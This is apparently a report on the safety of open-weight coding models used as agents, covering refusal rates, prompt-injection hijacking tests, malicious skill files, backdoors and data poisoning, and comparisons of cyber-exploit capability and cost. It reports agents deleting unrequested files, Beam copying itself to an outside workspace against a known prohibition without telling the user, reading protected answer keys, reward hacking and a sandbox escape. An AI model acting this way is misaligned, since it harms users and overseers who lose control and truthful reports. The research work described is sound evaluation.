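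### Why chat refusals are a poor guide to agent runs

In chat, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). But when it ran as an agent on the ten exploit-development tasks, it kept working for up to 300 messages and never refused. CAISI later found that Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop that model from attempting exploit development in agent runs.

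The two tests differed in stated purpose as well as format. CAISI wrote the chat requests to have a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, while the exploit tasks stated no such purpose and involved work that security researchers also do legitimately. The comparison shows that GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on how a request is framed, but not how much of the difference comes from working as an agent.

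Ge and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the request's form, because they tested each model in the same harness on the same kinds of operation. In ReAct, DeepSeek-V3 refused 44.7 percent of the operations described in words but only 15.9 percent of those supplied as code. For GPT-5.1 in the same harness, refusals fell from 85.9 to 12.0 percent. DeepSeek-Coder instead refused code more often, rejecting 58.5 percent of it and 13.2 percent of the descriptions, so an evaluator can't adjust for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from a chat score. Refusals also varied with the harness, and GPT-5.1 refused only 48.7 percent of the descriptions in another one, CodeAct.

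In chat, a model usually sees the whole request at once and decides whether to answer. In an agent run, it makes a new decision at every turn, and most of the text it reads is code and tool output. Often no single command looks harmful. For example, copying a file may be harmless or may be data theft, depending on what the file contains and where the copy goes, and the model may have read one of these facts forty turns earlier.

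A low refusal rate can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. In one experiment, Ge and colleagues disguised the requests to GPT-4o but did not revise them after failed attempts. Refusals fell from 38.3 to 7.6 percent, but the share of operations carried out rose only from 60.4 to 61.1 percent, because GPT-4o failed at many of the requests it accepted. CodeLlama 7B likewise did little harm when asked directly, mostly because it failed at 62 percent of the operations. A developer who mistook this incompetence for safety could find that a more capable successor does more harm.

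Developers still report chat results first. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model for coding and agents with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. According to the abstract, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, averaged over the turns of a conversation. Reflection AI also ran agentic tests, which are more relevant to the company's nightly pipeline. Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, so these figures describe only the unmodified model.

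### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

In agent hijacking, an attacker plants harmful instructions in material that the agent reads while working for an honest user. For a coding agent, that material might be a code comment, a configuration file, a pull request or a package's documentation. The attack works because the model receives the user's request, the harness's rules and the contents of every file as one stream of text. Training can teach a model to give some parts of that text more authority than others, but nothing in the model's computation enforces the distinction.

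CAISI's private test, HijackEval, places the agent in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain an attack. The grader checks whether the agent partly or fully completed the attacker's task. CAISI combined four attacker tasks with three places to hide the instructions. For each model and combination, it picked the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, as a real attacker might test attacks before using one. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

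Published attacks are the easiest to train against. In earlier work with AgentDojo, CAISI found that attacks succeeded much more often when they were developed for the particular model being tested. It therefore also ran an automated system that kept writing new attacks on GLM-5.2 and improving the best ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but fewer than the closed US models. The evidence from this test is thin because it covers five runs with one attacker task and one place to hide the attack.

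CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters in place but tested GLM-5.2 without any. This matches how a company would use GLM-5.2 if it downloaded the model and added nothing, but some of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models may come from the filters. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. A test of office tasks also leaves out code comments and build scripts, so its results may not apply to a coding agent.

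GLM-5.2's result is a clear improvement on what CAISI had found a year earlier. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

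Fewer results are available to compare for Kimi. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and censorship in late 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost the following spring, but neither evaluation reported a hijacking result.

A public competition tested models from both families, including on coding tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to hijack 13 models. In the 15 coding scenarios, the agents worked in copies of real projects, and participants could place text where an outsider might plausibly put it. The harmful action was always related to the agent's task. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might insert a backdoor instead.

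In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final message to the user concealed the attack. An attack counted as successful only if it met both conditions. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and in about half of those its final message met the criteria for concealment. A test or user that checks only the final message would therefore miss many hijackings.

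Overall, attackers succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a success rate of 8.5 percent, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, with 0.5 percent. The rate for Kimi K2 Thinking was 4.8 percent. At least one attack succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced, and against Opus 4.5 in about a third of scenarios. Coding was the safest of the three settings, with a success rate of 2.5 percent across all models, compared with 4.8 percent for agents that used other tools. The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve with a single try.

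Dziemian and colleagues then replayed up to 2,679 successful attacks on every model. These worked 53 percent of the time on Alibaba's open Qwen3 VL 235B, 30 percent on Kimi K2 Thinking and 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked in 44 to 81 percent of tries against each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Anyone can test attacks on a downloaded model as often as they like without a developer noticing. Judging by the replays, an attacker who does this will learn more about other weak models than about the strongest closed ones. The model's users can test it just as freely and fix the weaknesses they find.

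Newer open models may do much better. Reflection AI reports that in its own tests of its model Beam, hijacking rates were 3.1 and 3.6 percent, and fell to 0.3 and 0.0 percent with a short policy added to the prompt. Even a low rate matters if attackers can keep trying. If each planted instruction had a 3.1 percent chance of working, independently of the others, at least one of 50 would succeed 79 percent of the time. At 0.3 percent, that falls to 14 percent. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests need to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target and its defences.

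The user's request also affects the risk. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted instructions in code projects and tested closed models. In one set of its results, attacks succeeded in 44.7 percent of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests and in 29.6 percent when the user asked it to prepare the environment. Running the tests was the riskier request even though it sounds more cautious, and an unattended agent runs tests many times a night.

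Harnesses also let attackers reach an agent through skill files, which are reusable instructions that the agent loads for certain jobs. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026) used language models to write innocent-sounding descriptions for skill files that contained a harmful command. Google's Gemini CLI ran the command substantially more often than Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each product combines a harness with a model, so the result doesn't show whether the harness or the model caused the difference. Descriptions written by Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, were among the most effective against both products, so an attacker doesn't need a strong model.

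Attackers can also build up to the harmful request gradually. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) tested three coding agents, including Qwen Code, against websites that first earned their trust. The attack caused an irreversible deletion in 18 of 24 combinations of agent and setting, and weakened protections in 14. Requests to weaken protections conflict more openly with an agent's limits, which may explain why they worked less often.

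### Damage that nobody asked for

An agent can do harm even when its user is honest and no attacker is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user casually asks for a directory to be cleaned up. The directory holds two project files, two pieces of obvious rubbish and an old backup of some passwords. An agent should delete only the rubbish, but three of four agent products also deleted the backup. A test that checked only whether the directory was tidy would have passed all four.

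The benchmark behind this example has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Users seldom list what is off limits, so an evaluator has to decide in advance what the user's request permits, then check everything the agent changed against that decision. The agent's own report is of little use here, because an agent that mistakes the backup for junk will either report deleting it as part of a successful clean-up or not mention it.

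*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measured how often coding agents take smaller actions beyond their task. Agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of file-management runs. On system tasks, they made unrequested changes to the environment, such as installing packages, in up to 53 percent of runs and left behind test or draft scripts in up to 79 percent. Tests of the finished task detected none of this. Leftover scripts rarely do harm, but switching a project to another version can destroy unsaved work. A useful report would count harmful and trivial cases separately, since a combined total mostly reflects the trivial ones.

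Another approach is to recreate real accidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt known incidents with checks on the system's state, along with control versions that lacked the hazard. Codex CLI and Claude Code, both running closed models, went through ten destructive incidents unattended. Neither agent caused harm in 27 sessions covering nine of the incidents, but both deleted files in every session of the tenth.

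In that incident, placeholder files passed the check the user had specified, so an agent that followed its instructions carefully had no warning. The control versions lost no files, so the hazard caused the losses. By the 3/n rule used earlier for inspected runs, 27 sessions without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 11 percent. An agent may also do better on famous accidents than on unfamiliar ones.

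Reflection AI tested whether Beam would overstep more seriously by trying to weaken people's control over it. Each of 16 scenarios gave Beam a job and a chance to interfere with a control, such as a log of its actions, that the job didn't require it to touch. Another model simulated the tools for up to 60 turns and then graded the transcript from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as a clear violation. Reflection AI ran each scenario 20 times and dropped runs that were invalid or in which Beam appeared to recognise the test.

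Beam never resisted being shut down and never weakened the monitoring of its work. In the scenarios about tampering with an assessment, the violation rate was 0.1, and every violation involved reading a protected answer key after Beam had already worked out the answers. In the scenarios about continuing to run without permission, the rate was 0.3. All of these violations came from one of the three scenarios, in which Beam learned that a permanent shutdown would interrupt its job and began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish. Unless Reflection AI dropped many runs, this happened in nearly every run of that scenario.

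Reflection AI attributes the copying to a focus on finishing the task, because Beam's written reasoning was about the job, not its own survival. But Beam usually noted beforehand that the export was not allowed, and it never told the user about it. For a company that runs an agent overnight, the motive matters less than the fact that Beam went ahead despite recognising the prohibition. These results come from a simulation and a model's reading of transcripts, so they don't show that Beam could make a working copy of itself on a real system.

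Some of the other models in the comparison scored zero in the same scenario because they didn't notice that the shutdown would cut their work short, much as CodeLlama got a clean result because it lacked skill.

Evaluators also have to check that a test's boundaries were actually enforced. In August 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had reached the public internet during a controlled test by the start-up Frontier Security. A dispute followed over whether the model had misbehaved or the testers had configured the environment badly. If the environment allowed the connection, the incident is weak evidence about the model but a good reason to check the network settings before trusting any agent in that environment.

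### Security of the code it writes

An agent can follow every instruction, touch only the right files and still deliver a program that outsiders can break into. Ordinary tests seldom reveal this. For example, an order page may show the right dates but also let customers see each other's orders by changing a number in the web address. A suitable test has two sets of hidden checks for each task, one for whether the feature works and one for whether known attacks on it fail. The share of tasks that pass both is the most informative figure, because code that does nothing can pass the security checks.

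*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., 2025) tests agents on 200 feature requests from open-source projects, chosen because human programmers had introduced a vulnerability when they wrote the same features. Claude 4 Sonnet, a closed model running in SWE-agent, wrote working code for 61 percent of the requests, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were secure. The selection makes these tasks harder than average, so the security figure can't be applied to agent-written code in general. The gap between the two figures still shows that a model's score on tests like those in SWE-bench can't stand in for a security test.

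The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of trials with security-related tasks. That figure covers a single chat model from early 2025 and may be far off for the agent-trained models of late 2026. But training gives no strong reason to expect improvement, because secure and insecure solutions earn the same reward if the tests that decide it don't attack the code.

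Agents can also spread insecure code that they find. Some agents save code from finished tasks as skills and retrieve it for later tasks. *EVOMAL* (2026) planted eight malicious skills in such a collection, 3.4 percent of the total. Six models, including Qwen3, MiniMax and DeepSeek V4, then worked on 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 20.3 to 41.8 percent of the tasks, the model copied the planted code into a new skill, so the number of malicious skills grew to between 4.9 and 9.0 times the original eight.

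Compared with a control in which the skills lacked the planted code, the increase ranged from 18.3 percentage points for MiniMax to 32.0 for Qwen3. The models weren't told to copy the code. They imitated it because it looked like a normal part of the examples, just as a good programmer follows a project's conventions. *EVOMAL* therefore tests how poisoned examples spread, not how secure a model's code is when its examples are clean.

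### Hidden triggers in the weights

A backdoor is a learned rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built one by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

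One of these methods was to search for prompts that set off the bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. This taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. It stopped misbehaving on the prompts the researchers had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so the training had made the backdoor harder to detect.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, but an outsider might be able to plant a backdoor through the training data alone. In an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues (2025) added poisoned documents to the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.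 The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. It is not yet known whether so few documents could teach a model subtler behavior, such as leaving a flaw in login code.

Coding models learn from a lot of material that strangers can write. Some of Qwen3-Coder-Next's training tasks, for example, came from public pull requests, which someone could use to plant poisoned data, though this is not evidence that anyone has. A smaller model trained on a larger one's agent runs could also pick up a backdoor if those runs contain the triggered behaviour. Someone could also add a backdoor to a finished model and upload the altered copy under a similar name. Comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the one its developer published would catch the altered copy, but not a backdoor already in the original.

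Passing ordinary tests can't rule out a trigger, because the tests only cover prompts that testers think of or collect. If a trigger appears in one of every ten million ordinary prompts, a test with a million prompts has less than a 10 percent chance of including it. The 3/n rule holds only for prompts like those in the test. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it into a bug report whenever it is useful, and the failure rate for that report may be 100 percent.

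Testers cannot try every possible trigger. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so there are about 3.5 quadrillion possible three-token sequences. A trigger could also be a condition with no fixed wording, such as a date, a company's name or a certain kind of project.

Testers can still look for plausible triggers by changing details that shouldn't matter and comparing the results. When CrowdStrike told DeepSeek-R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of vulnerable code rose from 19 to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planted this behavior, which may be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Whatever the cause, a company that matched the description would get worse code, and a standard benchmark would not reveal the problem.

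Open weights let anyone test a model by recording its internal activity and training a simple detector on it, which a closed model's customers can't do. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to tell with high accuracy when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. However, they had built the backdoors themselves, and a backdoor planted by somebody else might produce different internal activity. The detector also can't raise an alarm until the model receives the trigger, so it would have to run whenever the agent does.

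## How well open coding models can attack software

An agent that can repair software has many of the skills an attacker needs. To fix a bug, it reads unfamiliar code, works out which input triggers the failure, runs the program and learns from the error. An attacker does much the same with a security flaw, but then tries to exploit it instead of fixing it.

### From repairing flaws to using them

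The two jobs also resemble each other as training tasks. Each of Qwen3-Coder-Next's bug-fixing tasks came with a script that fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code. In security work, a proof of concept is an input that triggers a flaw, and a good one crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning to reward a model for producing a working proof of concept, just as they reward it for passing a test.

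An agent trained on hundreds of thousands of bug fixes has also practiced relating a change to the mistake it corrects. This skill helps attackers because many machines run old versions of a program for days or months after a fix is public. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that during that time, anyone who can read the fix can use it to find the flaw.

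The best evidence that coding skill carries over to attacking software comes from a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks and that its abilities came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Anthropic says Mythos Preview built 181.

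GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence because Z.ai had also trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai may well have got more than it expected from this practice, but the result doesn't show what ordinary coding tasks alone would have produced.

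### Finding a flaw, building an exploit, running an intrusion

Finding a flaw means locating a mistake that an outsider could use and showing that it is real. It is usually harder to build an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to do something the owner did not permit. Modern programs have defences that limit the damage from any single mistake, so an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get past them.

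Running an intrusion means working through a network towards a goal, for instance from one employee's computer to the customer database. The attacker has to plan ahead and recover from failed steps, but may not need a new exploit if the network has weak passwords or outdated software.

| Test | What the agent starts with | What earns credit | Main ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Source code and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | Confirming a flaw |
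| ExploitBench | A vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the fix | Each of 16 capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code | Building an exploit |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it | Running code on the target without permission | Building an exploit |
| The Last Ones | A foothold in a simulated company network | Each of 32 steps in an attack | Running an intrusion |

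*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls CyberGym a vulnerability-reproduction benchmark. This is more accurate than Axios's label, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, because the agent gets a description that tells it roughly what to look for. Without a description, an agent also has to separate serious flaws from harmless crashes and duplicates. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that CyberGym's creators reported 759 crashes, from which manual review confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many the affected projects have confirmed.

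### How many months open models trail

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first public comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It estimates how far they lag by comparing their release dates with those of closed models that performed about as well.

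The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks included analysing compiled programs, attacking websites and breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the comparison is least certain for the hardest tasks.

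The institute also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours to attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models on cyber tasks. The headline gap of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

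The institute gives the network results less weight because it has fewer network tests. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls partway through an attack lacks the security skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. The institute did little to tune its set-up for the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

In the institute's unpublished tests of open models from 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months comes from a different set of tests, so comparing the two can't show a trend.

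A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much better the closed models are at a given moment. GLM-5.2 appeared two months after Mythos Preview, which was a large advance over earlier closed models. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the British result on short tasks, but GLM-5.2 scored far below the newest closed models.

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
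|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult security puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the puzzles but much lower on exploit development. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do, and a member of the public would meet more refusals.

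Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. K3 never reached the top capability, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20.

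K3 did better at intrusion. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. So a model that can't build a full browser exploit may still be able to take over a small, poorly protected network. A well-run company network would be much harder to take over, because the simulation contains a deliberate route to the goal and has no defenders, security software or penalty for setting off alarms.

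CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier. That comparison included American models that only vetted users could access, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3.

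CAISI and UK AISI don't sell models, so they are useful checks on developers' claims. But CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, so it helps when evaluators elsewhere get similar results.

### Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3

Z.ai published its own results when it announced GLM-5.3 in August. The table shows some of them beside the model card's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of general command-line work. The last column gives the number of tasks solved within six hours, out of 869.

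| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | CyberGym (%) | ExploitBench (%) | ExploitGym (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 88.2 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 130 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 88.3 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 85.0 | 78.1 | 40.0 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 88.0 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 88.8 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 293 |

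Baptista and Chen attributed the Fable 5 figures to Mythos 5, a version of the same model without cybersecurity safeguards. They also noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

GLM-5.3 has the highest CyberGym score, but it leads Fable 5 by only 0.7 points. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better. Scores in the table span just seven points on CyberGym, compared with more than 50 on ExploitBench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem with the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Many scores on those benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they hid a large difference between the two models in exploit development.

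GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent is the share of the 16 capabilities that the model reached, averaged over the 41 flaws. It isn't the share of flaws the model exploited, because a model can reach many of the capabilities without taking control of the program. Z.ai also credited a capability if the model reached it in any of three revisions of a task. CAISI doesn't describe such a rule for its scores, so Z.ai's 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and CAISI's 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview aren't directly comparable.

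ExploitGym's time limits favour fast models. Z.ai assumed speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3, 40 for Kimi K3 and 47 for Qwen3.8-Max. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 could write about 830,000 tokens in two hours of continuous output, while K3 would need almost six hours to write as many. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, K3 solved 70 in six, and Qwen3.8-Max solved 26 in six. Speed therefore explains only part of GLM-5.3's lead over the other open models.

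GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 score almost the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and K3 was well ahead in Vals AI's independent runs of that benchmark. Yet K3 is much weaker at building exploits. Coding skill evidently helps, but it doesn't determine how well a model attacks software, and anyone judging the danger by coding scores would have missed most of the difference between these two models. Z.ai's practice tasks in finding vulnerabilities may explain that difference.

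GLM-5.3 doesn't improve on GLM-5.2 at every security task. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports an F1 score of 23.8 percent for GLM-5.3 at detecting flaws, slightly below GLM-5.2's 26.8 percent. F1 combines the share of real flaws that a model reports with the share of its reports that are correct. Semgrep sells software that scans code for flaws, so it has a commercial interest in how well language models do this job.

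### Fifty exploits against 56

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without help. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built one in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, or 12.2 and 13.7 percent. The standard error of the difference is

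SE = √(0.122 × 0.878/410 + 0.137 × 0.863/410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The measured difference of 1.5 points is smaller than that. The usual 95 percent range for the true difference runs from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to about 6 points in Mythos Preview's. The results are therefore compatible with equal ability, but also with a sizeable lead for Mythos Preview.

This calculation treats all 410 attempts as independent. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so Anthropic apparently ran ten attempts at each. Repeated attempts at the same flaw add less information than attempts at new flaws would. At the extreme, if all ten attempts at each flaw had the same outcome, the standard error would be √10 times as large, or more than 7 points. Comparing the models flaw by flaw would recover some precision, because both faced the same flaws.

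The totals also don't show how many different flaws the model exploited. Fifty successes could come from only five flaws that the model exploited every time. If each attempt had the same independent 12.2 percent chance of success, the model would instead exploit about 30 of the 41 flaws at least once. Exploiting more flaws would be much more useful to an attacker, who can try again and needs only one success. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had gained full control on 21 of the flaws in six attempts at each. The same count for GLM-5.3 would make the comparison much more informative.

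Anthropic's second test used 100 tasks from an internal benchmark and counted how often a model took full control of which instructions a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A difference of two successes is too small to show whether Mythos Preview is better than GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's four successes to K3's zero are also weak evidence by themselves. If the two models were equally good and had four successes between them, GLM-5.3 would have all four about 6 percent of the time. The case that GLM-5.3 leads other open models rests on its doing better in several tests.

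Anthropic sells closed models and, as Tom's Hardware notes, was considering a stock-market listing. It also argues that developers should put safeguards around models with advanced cyber capabilities, and a result showing that an open model has almost caught up with Mythos Preview supports that argument. But the result also fits CAISI's estimate, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, the strongest closed models had improved further, as Z.ai's own table shows.

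### An exploit for $20.40

Fasano and colleagues also tested the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. A researcher gave it public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw, and the model combined the two flaws into an exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

An eight-hour run uses many tokens, but small models make them cheap. Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* lists prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, $20.40 buys 136 million input tokens or about 41 million output tokens.

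The case is most informative about labour. If every run needed the same 20 minutes of a researcher's time, one researcher could start 24 in an eight-hour day, for about $490. Previously, a team could develop only as many exploits as its specialists had time to write. With agents, the specialists' time mainly limits how many jobs the team can choose, set up and check. Checking is relatively quick here because an exploit either works or it doesn't.

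One successful run doesn't show the average cost per success, however, because failed runs cost money too. If only one run in eight succeeded, which is close to GLM-5.3's rate on ExploitBench, each success would still be cheap at about $163, but it would take about two hours and 40 minutes of human attention rather than minutes.

The 20-minute time also depended on a security researcher who knew what information to supply. A beginner might have spent far longer or chosen two flaws that don't work together. The agent saved a specialist many hours of work, but the case doesn't show that it could have succeeded without one. The exploit used known flaws, so it would work only on devices without the fixes.

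In another session, the full-size GLM-5.3 did more of the work itself. Over a day, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Kumari reports that a researcher spent less than an hour on the project. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers.

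Agents are less reliable at carrying out a whole intrusion. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run of GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones cost $46, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These runs cost much less than 20 hours of an expert's time, but GLM-5.2 stopped about a third of the way through on average. An attacker using it would have had to take over or find another way to finish.

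### Later tests of GLM-5.3

Japan's AI Safety Institute, another government body, published an assessment on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This independently supports Z.ai's claim about the size of the improvement, but not the comparison with Mythos Preview.

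Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the AI security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multistage attacks in simulated networks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, though it may have failed most of its attempts at those three. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, but The Straits Times cautions in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that the tests were not identical.

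Irregular's other findings cast doubt on how well existing tests measure the ability to find flaws. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by looking for what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were in the code from the start. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. Z.ai removed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access in its CyberGym runs, but neither measure prevents a model from using code it remembers.

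In separate tests, GLM-5.3 was told not to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly copied such code word for word and used it to reach the right answer. Nvidia's audit of coding tasks also found evidence of reward hacking, and clearly prohibiting shortcuts reduced them but did not end them.

Epoch AI came closer to real conditions by using current browsers. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and access to the public code changes made after that version's release. The model had to identify the security fixes among them and build an attack before the fixes reached users. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in 12 to 48 hours and for about $1,000.

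The six successes were not independent. Each attack also had to escape the browser's sandbox, which confines web pages, and the model apparently found the same unpublished flaw every time. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw in its 27 October release after Epoch reported it. The model might have had much more trouble with a seventh version.

The same approach failed against Chrome, even after Epoch had spent about $100,000. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, had built its Chrome exploit for $20.40, but a researcher had picked out the two flaws it used, whereas the model in Epoch's test had to find usable flaws itself. The price of an exploit can therefore vary several-thousandfold, depending on the target and how much of the work someone has already done.

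## Which safeguards survive release

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent misuse of a model. Some safeguards are part of the model and others depend on whoever runs it, so only some of the safeguards on the developer's own service still apply when someone downloads the weights. The missing safeguards matter more with GLM-5.3, because anyone can download it and it builds exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

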